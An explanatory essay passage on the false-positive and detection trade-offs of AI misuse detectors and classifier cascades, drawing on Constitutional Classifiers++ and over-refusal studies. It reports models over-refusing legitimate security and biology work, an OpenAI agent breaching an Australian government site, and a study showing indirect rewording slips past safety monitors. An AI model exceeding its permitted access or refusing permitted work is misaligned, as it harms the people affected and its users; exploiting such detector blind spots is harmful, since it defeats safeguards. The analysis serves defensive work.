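Computer security researchers faced the same problem in the 1990s. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) analyzes it for systems that search computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how rare something is when interpreting a test for it. The paper's introductory example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

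Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen computers that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Grouping the records into events of ten gives 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a perfectly sensitive detector raises two correct alarms and one false alarm a day, a precision of 66%. If sensitivity drops to 70%, precision is still 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the detector raises 100 false alarms a day and precision drops to about 2%. He concluded that the false positive rate limits the usefulness of such a system much more than its sensitivity does.

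He was also concerned that a security officer who learns that alarms are usually false will start to ignore them, including the correct ones. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false.

This part of the argument applies to chatbots only when a person reviews the alarms, because false alarms don't fatigue software that blocks an answer or switches to a weaker model. But at a 1% false positive rate, users would still get a worse answer or none in 9,999 harmless exchanges out of the million.

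Axelsson's formula also gives the chance that an exchange without an alarm is harmless. In the example with a 1% false positive rate, the detector raises no alarm on 989,906 exchanges. Five of these are harmful, so 99.9995% are harmless. Because 99.99% of all the exchanges were harmless to begin with, a detector that never raised an alarm would do almost as well by this measure.

One response is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. In an invented chatbot example, 1 account in 10,000 sends only harmful requests and gets harmful answers. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance that an account is harmful rises from 0.9% after an alarm on one exchange to 47% after alarms on two.

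Errors on the same account are unlikely to be independent, though. A toxicologist might trigger the detector every day for the same harmless reason, so a second false alarm would add little information. Waiting for a second alarm also lets the first harmful answer through, which may be acceptable for spam but not for instructions that someone needs to read only once.

### How a cascade changes the sum

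A cascade gets additional evidence from a second detector instead of a second exchange. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on finding objects in images. Their first layer used little computation and rejected the vast majority of negative examples, leaving heavier computation for the ambiguous ones.

Suppose the first stage flags 99 of the 100 harmful exchanges and 10% of the harmless ones. If the system refused every flagged exchange, it would refuse nearly 100,000 harmless ones. In a cascade, a flag only sends the exchange to the second stage. Suppose the second stage flags 96% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

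| | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| In the traffic | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the first stage | 99 | 99,990 |
| Flagged by both stages | 95 | 500 |

The cascade has the same precision, 16%, as a single detector with a false positive rate of 0.05%. Because a final alarm requires both stages to flag the exchange, their rates multiply:

- sensitivity = s₁ × s₂ = 99% × 96% = 95%
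- false positive rate = f₁ × f₂ = 10% × 0.5% = 0.05%

Here s₂ and f₂ are the second stage's rates on the exchanges that reach it. They may differ from its rates on all traffic.

Requiring both stages to flag an exchange greatly reduces false alarms, but it also reduces sensitivity. If the first stage caught only 80% of harmful exchanges, the cascade could not catch more than 80%, even with a perfect second stage. The first threshold therefore has to be low enough to catch nearly all harmful exchanges. In their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set it low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from earlier tests. They set the second threshold so that the second stage, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

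The cascade also saves computation. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of the traffic, the average cost is

C = c₁ + e × c₂.

In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute per input as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The formula gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, which matches the share they report. Because the second stage processes only a tenth of the traffic, further savings have to come mainly from reducing the first stage's compute.

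### Which exchanges deserve the second look?

Cunningham and colleagues send the highest-scoring exchanges to the second stage. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues instead rank all samples by a probe's score and send the uncertain ones, the k% closest to the median, to a more compute-intensive classifier. They then average the two scores. They found this more consistent than sending the samples with the top or bottom scores.

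That choice makes sense when about half the samples are positive, because the median is then near the boundary between the two groups. It would work badly on the million exchanges. With k set to 10, the compute-intensive classifier would receive the exchanges between the 45th and 55th percentiles, but any reasonably good probe would put most of the 100 harmful ones in the top few percent. The design may suit its original purpose, since high-stakes conversations may be much more common than harmful ones, but a developer could not simply copy it for rare harm.

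A related design in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) escalates every text whose score lies within a chosen margin of the threshold. A wider margin reduces missed detections but increases running time. With a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 escalates scores from 0.10 to 0.20. A margin of 0.15 escalates scores from 0 to 0.30, and the second stage then takes most of the running time. When nearly all traffic is harmless, a good detector gives most of it scores near 0, so a margin that reaches 0 escalates most of the traffic and removes much of the benefit of a cascade.

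### When both detectors make the same mistake

Developers often know each detector's individual rates, but they can multiply them to predict how the cascade will perform only if the detectors' errors are independent. This means that a harmless exchange that the first detector flags is no more likely than any other harmless exchange to be flagged by the second.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe software that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. It reported many successful jailbreaks, but most of the outputs were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase from the request. They estimate that simple pattern-matching detectors of this kind catch 90% of successful attacks and also flag 30% of harmless outputs. If 5% of attacks succeed, only 14% of the alarms are correct. Adding a second detector with a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 10%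 would raise precision to 57% but lower sensitivity from 90% to 76.5%, if the two detectors' errors are independent. These figures are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured on a real cascade.

The two stages may not make their mistakes independently. Two detectors built from similar models and trained on similar examples may both react to alarming words, as Wang and colleagues' probes did to the question about killing a Python process. Suppose that, because of such shared errors, the second stage also flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless exchanges flagged by the first, and that it flags 0.5% of the others as before. The cascade then raises 1,495 false alarms instead of 500, and its precision falls from 16% to 6%. If the second stage made every mistake that the first did, it would remove no false alarms.

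Noumi and colleagues therefore recommend a second detector that differs from the first in some important way, such as one from another provider or one that uses another kind of evidence. They regard two prompts to the same model as effectively a single detector that takes longer to run.

When an alarm requires both detectors to fire, a miss by either one lets a harmful exchange through, so fewer get through if both detectors miss the same ones. Shared misses are a problem in systems where either detector can raise an alarm, because the second detector is meant to catch what the first one missed.

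### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for a cascade on real traffic. Its original Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma et al., 2025) are named after the "constitution", the written rules used to generate their synthetic training examples. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. The 2025 system increased computation by 23.7% and had a published refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic.

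The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, scores the whole exchange. Its first stage is a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of the model as it generates text. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a similar probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

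Scoring an answer while the model writes it creates many opportunities for false alarms, because a single flag at any point can block the rest of the answer. For example, a hypothetical probe that wrongly flagged 1 token in 100,000, independently, would wrongly flag about 1% of 1,000-token answers. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging their probe's scores so that one odd token has little effect. They averaged over 16 tokens at a time in training and used a running average when the probe was in use.

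They also changed the probe's training. Training labels apply to the whole exchange, so a harmless opening is labelled "harmful" if the answer becomes dangerous later. To avoid penalising the probe for correctly scoring that opening as harmless, they weighted the error at each token in proportion to exp(z̄/τ), where z̄ is the averaged score and τ sets how sharply the weighting favours high scores. Tokens with low scores therefore add little to the total error, while a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot, which trains the probe to avoid false alarms.

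When the probe's score passes the first threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Both scores are log-odds, which are positive when a detector's estimated probability of harm is above 50%. Suppose the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3. The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a moderately positive probe score. The second stage is therefore an *ensemble*, which combines the scores of both detectors instead of ignoring the first result.

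Combining the probe with the small classifier helps most if their errors differ. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract dangerous information, the two agreed less in how they ranked the exchanges than two separate classifiers did. This supports using two kinds of detector, but because the exchanges were all attempts to cause harm, it doesn't show how often both detectors raise the same false alarm on ordinary traffic. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. In the first stage these mistakes only use extra computation, but the probe's score also has slightly more than half the weight in the final decision.

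The system ran for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the final score flagged 0.05%. In a million exchanges, that would be 55,000 second checks and 500 flags. The table compares Anthropic's successive systems, with costs relative to the first.

| System | Relative cost | Share of production traffic refused |
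|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors for requests and outputs | 100 | 0.073% |
| One detector for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| First two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then ensemble | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The formula explains the last step well. The probe uses almost no compute, so the total drops from 0.43 to about 0.055 times the compute of the second stage, which matches the eightfold reduction Cunningham and colleagues report. The headline 40-fold reduction compares the final system with the single exchange detector, which uses the most compute in the table. Compared with the separate detectors, the reduction is about 29-fold, and not all of it comes from the cascade, because the researchers also switched to newer models and made the software more efficient.

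The improvement in refusals depends even more on the choice of baseline. The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% starts from the published rate for the 2025 system. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of that design refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the reduction about a third. The final system flagged slightly more traffic than the two systems before it, but the measurements come from different periods and models, so such small differences may not mean much. The evidence that detection now takes less compute is therefore stronger than the evidence that refusals fell.

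### Why a refusal rate is not a false positive rate

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". In the paper, it is the share of *all* queries that the system flagged. Nobody can know in advance which live queries are harmless, so the figure includes correct alarms as well as false ones:

flag rate = bs + (1 − b)f.

If a system flags 500 of a million exchanges (0.05%) with a sensitivity of 95%, its precision depends on how many exchanges were harmful. About 2% of the alarms are correct if 10 exchanges were harmful, 19% if 100 were, and 95% if 500 were. Across these three cases, the false positive rate falls from 0.049% to 0.041% to 0.0025%. The flag rate is therefore a useful upper limit on the false positive rate, provided that the detector is at least as likely to flag harmful exchanges as harmless ones, but we can't tell from the flag rate alone whether most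 of the alarms are false.

People could estimate precision by reviewing a sample of the flagged exchanges, but sensitivity is much harder to estimate from live traffic. With 100 harmful exchanges and 95% sensitivity, the detector would miss five, which would be mixed in with more than 999,000 others. A reviewer who read 10,000 exchanges at random from that group would probably find none of the five.

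Other flag rates from 2026 use different units. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it said the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and a session can contain many exchanges. If every session had 20 exchanges and flags were independent, flags in 5% of sessions would mean flags on about 0.26% of exchanges. Real flags probably cluster in certain sessions, so the true share could be higher. The Fable safeguards also cover far more than the weapons content in the Constitutional Classifiers++ paper, including offensive hacking and attempts to copy the model's abilities, so the two rates are not comparable even after conversion.

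An average also doesn't show how much results differ between users. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and the model refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. A biologist could therefore have found the model almost unusable for work while the average across all sessions stayed below 5%.

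Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards. An update in August reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because Anthropic now lets the new model help people find software vulnerabilities. Permitting more uses can reduce alarms without making the detector better at separating harmful from harmless text. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports only that the safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

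### The price of breadth

Constitutional Classifiers++ reached its low flag rate on harms that its developers had specified in advance. A broad detector has to cover many more kinds of harm. Suppose a developer runs 20 detectors, each for a different kind of harm, with a false positive rate of 0.05% each. If they rarely flag the same harmless exchange, their combined false positive rate is close to 1%, or about 10,000 false alarms per million exchanges. Precision would stay at 16% if each kind of harm were as common as the one in the example, at 100 per million exchanges, because correct alarms would also increase. Precision would fall if the added kinds were rarer, as unforeseen harms may well be.

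In published results, broad detectors raise far too many false alarms for a system that blocks answers directly. Feng and colleagues' supervised classifier caught 31.3% of unfamiliar harms at a 1% false positive rate. If a million exchanges contained 100 such harms, it would raise about 320 false alarms for each correct one. Chen and colleagues' FreqMask-KM, which caught 47% at a 5% false positive rate, would raise more than 1,000 for each correct one.

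A broad detector is more plausible as a first stage, where flagging 5% of harmless traffic is acceptable. FreqMask-KM would still miss more than half of the harmful exchanges at that threshold, and a lower threshold would send more traffic to the second stage. The second stage would also have to recognise unfamiliar harm. A supervised classifier trained on a fixed list of harms might dismiss the exchanges that the broad detector was added to find. A general-purpose model may be a better choice, since such models did better than specialised detectors in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, but it would cost more per exchange.

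## What does a false alarm cost, and what does a missed detection cost?

The false positive rate treats all false alarms equally, whether they interrupt a school essay or a security team's response to an attack, and sensitivity treats all harmful texts equally. But the harm from a false alarm depends on who sent the text and what the alarm triggers, and the harm from a missed detection depends first on whether the model would have answered.

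### Harmless requests that look harmful

A false alarm usually leaves the user with no answer, or with a worse one from a weaker model. This is a minor nuisance if another good model is available. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes putting one question from the molecular biologist Joshua Quick to six models. He asked how one method of removing the patient's own cells works in clinical metagenomics, where laboratories sequence all the DNA in a patient's sample to identify the microbes there. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and the other five models answered within 3 to 27 minutes. Quick gave 85% to two answers from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and 75% to the answer from Opus 5. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents, about twice as much as the refusal. One question and one grader aren't enough to rank the models, but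 this user lost little by going elsewhere.

Erratic refusals are harder to work around than predictable ones. According to bede.im, Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. Users can't rely on the model for a long task if they can't predict which questions will trigger an alarm.

Researchers call this error over-refusal, and two public benchmarks measure it. For *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as the question about killing a Python process. They also included unsafe requests, so that a model can't do well by answering everything. They found substantial over-refusal in several leading models of the time and blamed "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. One configuration of Llama 2 refused to explain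 how to blow up a balloon on the grounds that the question was "not meaningful".

*OR-Bench* (2024), by Cui, Chiang and colleagues, uses software to generate such prompts in much larger numbers. It counts a refusal as an error whenever a safe and plausible answer is possible. In one example, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief could use the same answer, so anyone who labels the request harmless is judging that it helps thieves little enough to be acceptable. Two developers could therefore disagree about whether an alarm on that request was false.

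XSTest and OR-Bench test whether models refuse prompts, but a detector can also score those prompts, as T3 did on OR-Bench with an AUROC above 0.9. The share of harmless prompts that a detector flags is its false positive rate on difficult cases, which should be well above its rate in ordinary traffic. Neither benchmark weights prompts by how much harm a refusal would do, so refusing to discuss Harry Potter's criminal history, an XSTest question, counts as much as refusing to help someone protect a business.

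### Specialists whose work resembles misuse

False alarms do the most harm to people whose legitimate work looks like an attack. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, analysed 2,390 requests for AI help from student teams at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where students defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was a mistake. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, but the rate was 43.8% for making systems more secure, 34.3% for analysing malware, 18.9% for responding to incidents and zero for reading logs.

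Models in Campbell's study were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request when it contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", even when students explained that they were defending a system. The tasks themselves probably account for some of this difference, since analysing malware is closer to misuse than reading logs is. Models also have a reason to discount the explanation, because attackers in recent breaches tricked models into believing that they were doing legitimate defensive work, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. The study covers refusals by models, not alarms from separate detectors, but a detector that relies on the same vocabulary would make similar mistakes.

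A refusal does more damage when time is short. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

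The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, ran it on the company's own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Hugging Face doesn't estimate how much time the blocked requests wasted, and it says it isn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models. It advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own equipment before an attack. This is good advice for companies with suitable hardware and engineers, but a small business or a hospital may have neither. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase to mean the delays that restrictive models cause security teams during incidents.

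Developers can reduce this harm by exempting people they have vetted. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme after the incident, CNA reports. But vetting takes time and effort. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product they were building. It found one, which took a single line to fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. To apply for an exemption, the engineer would have had to provide identification, give up any exemption from data retention and wait several business days, with no guarantee of approval. This is one angry account, but the delay alone would make such a process useless to a company that first applies in the middle of an attack.

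In biology, a developer may never learn whether an alarm was false. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which Anthropic's classifiers flagged a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have genetically modified the chikungunya virus, and the user was affiliated with a military research institute. Claude refused, and the user then tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

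Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic closed the researchers' accounts because they combined sensitive research with attempts to conceal it. Anthropic couldn't determine whether they meant any harm. Vaccine scientists use many of the same methods, so Anthropic may have stopped a weapons programme or cut off a legitimate scientist. Nobody can label such alarms correctly from the text, so Anthropic's false positive rate for these cases is uncertain even in principle.

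### Reviewers and operators

Each alarm sent to a human reviewer takes time to check. The detector in the earlier example raised 10,094 alarms in a million exchanges at a 1% false positive rate, and 95 of them were correct. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each alarm, checking them all takes 336 hours, or about 3.5 hours for every harmful exchange found. Anthropic's cascade flagged 0.05% of traffic, and at that rate, reviewing the alarms from a million exchanges would take 17 hours.

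In a 40-hour week, one reviewer could read about 1,200 of the 10,094 alarms. A random selection of that size would include about 11 of the 95 harmful exchanges, though starting with the highest scores should find more. The reviewer could instead read all the alarms at 14 seconds each. In both cases, false alarms lead to missed harm because nobody properly examines exchanges that the detector correctly flagged. Axelsson worried that people would also stop believing the alarms, but whether this happens to reviewers of chatbot conversations is an open question. Hugging Face reduces its security staff's workload by first using a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise, but that model could also miss real signals.

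For the operator, the most obvious cost of false alarms is lost customers. CNA reported fears that limits on security work would push customers from American AI companies to Chinese competitors. It's hard to tell how many have moved for this reason, since the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is also cheaper than the leading American models. The operator's detector also can't monitor users who move to an open-weight model, so false alarms can reduce the amount of harmful use it can catch.

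The consultant Lukasz Olejnik told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers have capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. The analyst Shrenik Kothari replied, in effect, that developers should vary access by customer instead of removing the safeguards. That seems right for large customers a developer can identify, but it doesn't help an unknown engineer with an urgent problem. An operator under pressure might take the easier course and loosen the threshold, as Chen and colleagues warned, or switch the detector off. Either would bring back missed detections for every user, including those who never had a false alarm.

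### The action sets the price

The same false alarm can cost almost nothing or end someone's access to a service.

| Action after an alarm | If the exchange is harmless | If the exchange is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | Almost no cost to the user | The answer gets through, but people can find it later |
| Run a second detector | More computation and perhaps a short delay | The answer gets through if the second detector misses it |
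| Ask a person to review it | Reviewer's time and loss of privacy for the user | Review may come after the user has the answer |
| Switch to a weaker model | A worse answer | The user gets less capable help |
| Refuse | No answer | The user gets nothing, but can try again |
| Restrict or close the account | The user loses access for all their work | The user needs another account to continue |

Developers handle similar requests differently. Claude Fable 5 falls back on an older model for cybersecurity questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol had protections designed to block such work, according to CNA. Switching to an older model does little harm when the question is easy. For a specialist who needs the stronger model, it may be no better than a refusal, and techtipsy complains that the older Claude model also resists security work.

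Leong reports that in the biology cases Anthropic banned some accounts and restricted suspicious ones to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are older and less capable. The restriction is a sensible compromise when intent is unclear, because it gives a malicious biologist less help without cutting off an innocent one. A ban affects every later exchange, including the harmless ones, so it should require much better evidence than a refusal does. A single alarm would rarely justify a ban when most alarms are false.

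### Why misses can be worse than they look

Developers can often repair a false alarm by apologising, correcting the detector and answering the question the next day, but they can't take back instructions for a weapon once somebody has read them. Many harmful outputs are only insults or bad advice, though, and missing one of those may do less harm than blocking a security team during an attack.

Test results also count each missed text as a single event, but a person who finds a way past the detector can reuse it and tell others. Even without such a method, repeated attempts may succeed. If a detector catches 95% of attempts and its errors are independent, a person who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. The developer can restrict the account after any flagged attempt, though the user in the chikungunya case responded to a refusal by looking for a way around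 it.

Missed detections are also harder to notice than false alarms. Users complain about false alarms, but the person who receives a harmful output has no reason to report it. When an AI agent causes the harm by itself, the victim may not know about it either.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. The table draws on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses documents the government released to parliament.

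| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the system and retrieves non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw | 88 |

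TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the breach to 18 June US time and reports a delay of 84 days before notification. The government said the agent did not access individual medical data, so the damage seems to have been limited.

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted in Information Age. A detector that flagged the run immediately could have avoided the first 54 days of delay, but not the 29 days that passed before OpenAI sent the email. The email, in effect a correct alarm, then went unread for almost 36 hours. The agent was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case is evidence of how long harm can stay hidden without them, but not of how often a detector would miss it.

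### Catching what the model would refuse anyway

Harmful content reaches the user only if the model answers a harmful request and the detector misses it, so it matters little whether the detector flags a request that the model refuses. The usual measure of sensitivity counts every harmful request equally, whether or not the model refuses it. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, separated the requests that a model answered from those it refused.

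Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared three versions of each, which differed in *explicitness*, meaning how directly they stated the aim. A language model did the rewriting, and language-model checks tested whether each version still asked for the same thing. Two people who checked a sample of 100 judged the meaning unchanged in 97% and 100% of cases. The 647 requests under-represent biology because the rewriting model refused to rewrite 29 others, most of them biological.

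Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B and counted a request as answered if at least one response gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in their bluntest form but answered them in a softer one. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original requests, and for 297 of the 344, both rated at least one answer as harmful. This suggests that the softer versions were not simply milder questions.

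Karne tested seven detectors, all of which scored only the request:

- **Text classifiers:** Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard.
- **Probes on Gemma's activations:** a linear probe that reads one token, and an attention probe that learns which tokens to weight.
- **Latent Guard:** Karne's own reimplementation of the detector from Zhao and colleagues.

At its threshold, each detector flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat messages. The table shows how each detector did on the indirect versions and how many of the 344 requests it missed.

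| Detector | Sensitivity, refused requests | Sensitivity, answered requests | Ratio | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |

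On the indirect versions, every detector caught a larger share of the requests Gemma refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. The gap for gpt-oss-safeguard is small enough that it could be due to chance, but its ratio was 2.0 on the direct versions. Five of the seven detectors had an AUROC of at least 0.85 on the indirect versions, so AUROC, the usual summary measure, would have given little warning of this gap.

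Overall sensitivity can hide the problem too. If a is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, then

overall sensitivity = a × (sensitivity on answered requests) + (1 − a) × (sensitivity on refused requests).

For the direct versions, the share of requests answered, a, is 71/647, or 11%. Llama Guard 3 caught 35% of the answered requests and 83% of the refused ones, which gives an overall sensitivity of about 77%. If it had caught none of the answered requests, its overall sensitivity would still have been about 74%. As a model refuses more requests, its detector's overall sensitivity depends less on the requests the model answers, which are the ones that matter.

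Gemma may be answering the less serious requests, in which case the detectors could reasonably let them pass. Karne checked this by dividing the requests into eight types of harm. For the four text classifiers together, the ratio was above 1 in every type, though severity could still vary within a type. Comparing indirect and blunt versions of the same request avoids this problem. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the indirect versions and 94% of the blunt ones, while gpt-oss-safeguard, the least affected, flagged 59% and 76%.

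The gap also appeared in variations of the experiment. With a second model, Qwen3-32B, the text classifiers' ratios on the indirect versions ranged from 1.0 to 3.4, and the best classifier missed 195 of 470 requests of the same kind. When Karne allowed a 10% false positive rate, the text classifiers still missed more than a third of Gemma's 344 requests on average.

Karne then chose the thresholds again using harmless messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations. With the WildChat thresholds, the detectors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of these messages, so they needed stricter thresholds to flag only 1%. Every detector's ratio went up, reaching 11.3 for the attention probe, and Qwen3Guard missed 330 of the 344 requests instead of 245.

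Catching a request that the model refuses can still be useful, so Karne goes slightly too far in claiming that it adds nothing. In the chikungunya case, Claude refused the request, but the alarm alerted Anthropic to a user who went on to look for a way around the refusal. A detector also protects against someone later finding a way to stop the model refusing. But for the narrower aim of keeping harmful answers from users, sensitivity on answered requests is the right measure, and developers can obtain it with a few thousand sampled responses.

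### Why a second detector adds so little

If one detector misses a request, another might catch it. Karne tested this with all 21 pairs of the seven detectors, raising an alarm when either one fired. (The cascades described earlier need both stages to fire.) With each detector at its own 1% threshold, the best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless messages, and at that rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed only 116.

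When Karne held each pair to a total false alarm rate of 1%, no pair did better than the best single detector. The best missed 163, and all seven detectors together missed 184. Averaging two detectors' scores beat the best single detector for only one pair, which missed 133.

Karne attributes this mainly to shared blind spots. 15 of the 21 pairs did miss the same requests more often than independent errors would predict, but the excess was small, at most 23 requests for any pair. Even with independent errors, the best pair would have missed 149 requests, hardly fewer than the 153 missed by a single detector. The larger problem seems to be the limit on false alarms. Two detectors that share a 1% limit each need a stricter threshold, so each misses more requests by itself.

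### The same wording affects the model and its detectors

Models and detectors both seem to treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. Karne measured Gemma's activations along a harmfulness direction like the one Zhao and colleagues found. For the 344 requests, the reading was 3.8 standard deviations lower on the softer version than on the blunt version of the same request. A detector that relies on this reading will tend to let through the requests that the model is about to answer. A similar reading inside Qwen3Guard, a separate text classifier, was also lower on the softer version.

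To test the effect directly, Karne calculated the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations for blunt and indirect versions of requests, then added it to the activations while Qwen3Guard scored indirect requests that Gemma had answered. This raised the share flagged from 26% to 100% without any change to the text. A random change of the same size had no effect. A difference calculated from harmless requests alone raised the rate to 96%, which suggests that Qwen3Guard responded to bluntness itself. Karne is cautious about this result, which comes from one intervention on one detector.

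### Better detection and its side effects

If wording misleads a detector, training it on the same request in several wordings should help. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the 647 requests and tested it on the rest, including 105 that Gemma had answered when they were worded indirectly. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the WildChat messages.

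| Additional training data | Sensitivity, answered requests | FPR, indirect harmless requests | FPR, harmless XSTest requests | Average sensitivity, 24 unfamiliar test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |

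Training on three wordings of harmful requests nearly closed the gap, but it also made the detector more likely to flag indirect wording in general, including 16.1% of indirect harmless requests. Adding three wordings of harmless requests to the training data mostly fixed this while keeping sensitivity at 89%.

The remaining problem was on XSTest, where the false positive rate rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. The rate on ordinary messages stayed at about 1%, so a developer who checked only those wouldn't have noticed the increase. The extra false alarms affect people who use alarming words for innocent reasons, and Campbell's competitors had the same problem. XSTest's questions are short and simple, though, so the rate may be different for specialists' longer requests.

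Karne reduced the false-alarm rate on XSTest to 4.8% by adding three wordings of harmless requests that contain alarming words, and by penalising the detector for changing its scores on harmless text. Sensitivity on answered requests stayed almost the same, at 88%, but sensitivity to requests that use persuasion fell from 36% to 23%.

Training on safe prompts from OR-Bench, the more obvious remedy, lowered the XSTest rate by only about 1 point and eliminated the improvement on unfamiliar test sets. When Karne added these prompts to training data that otherwise contained only the original wordings, the detector's sensitivity on answered requests fell from 42% to 4%. OR-Bench's safe prompts approach harmful topics indirectly, as do many real attempts to misuse a model, so the detector learned to classify that style as safe. A developer who trains on such a benchmark to reduce over-refusal could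 make missed detections, the more dangerous error, much more common.

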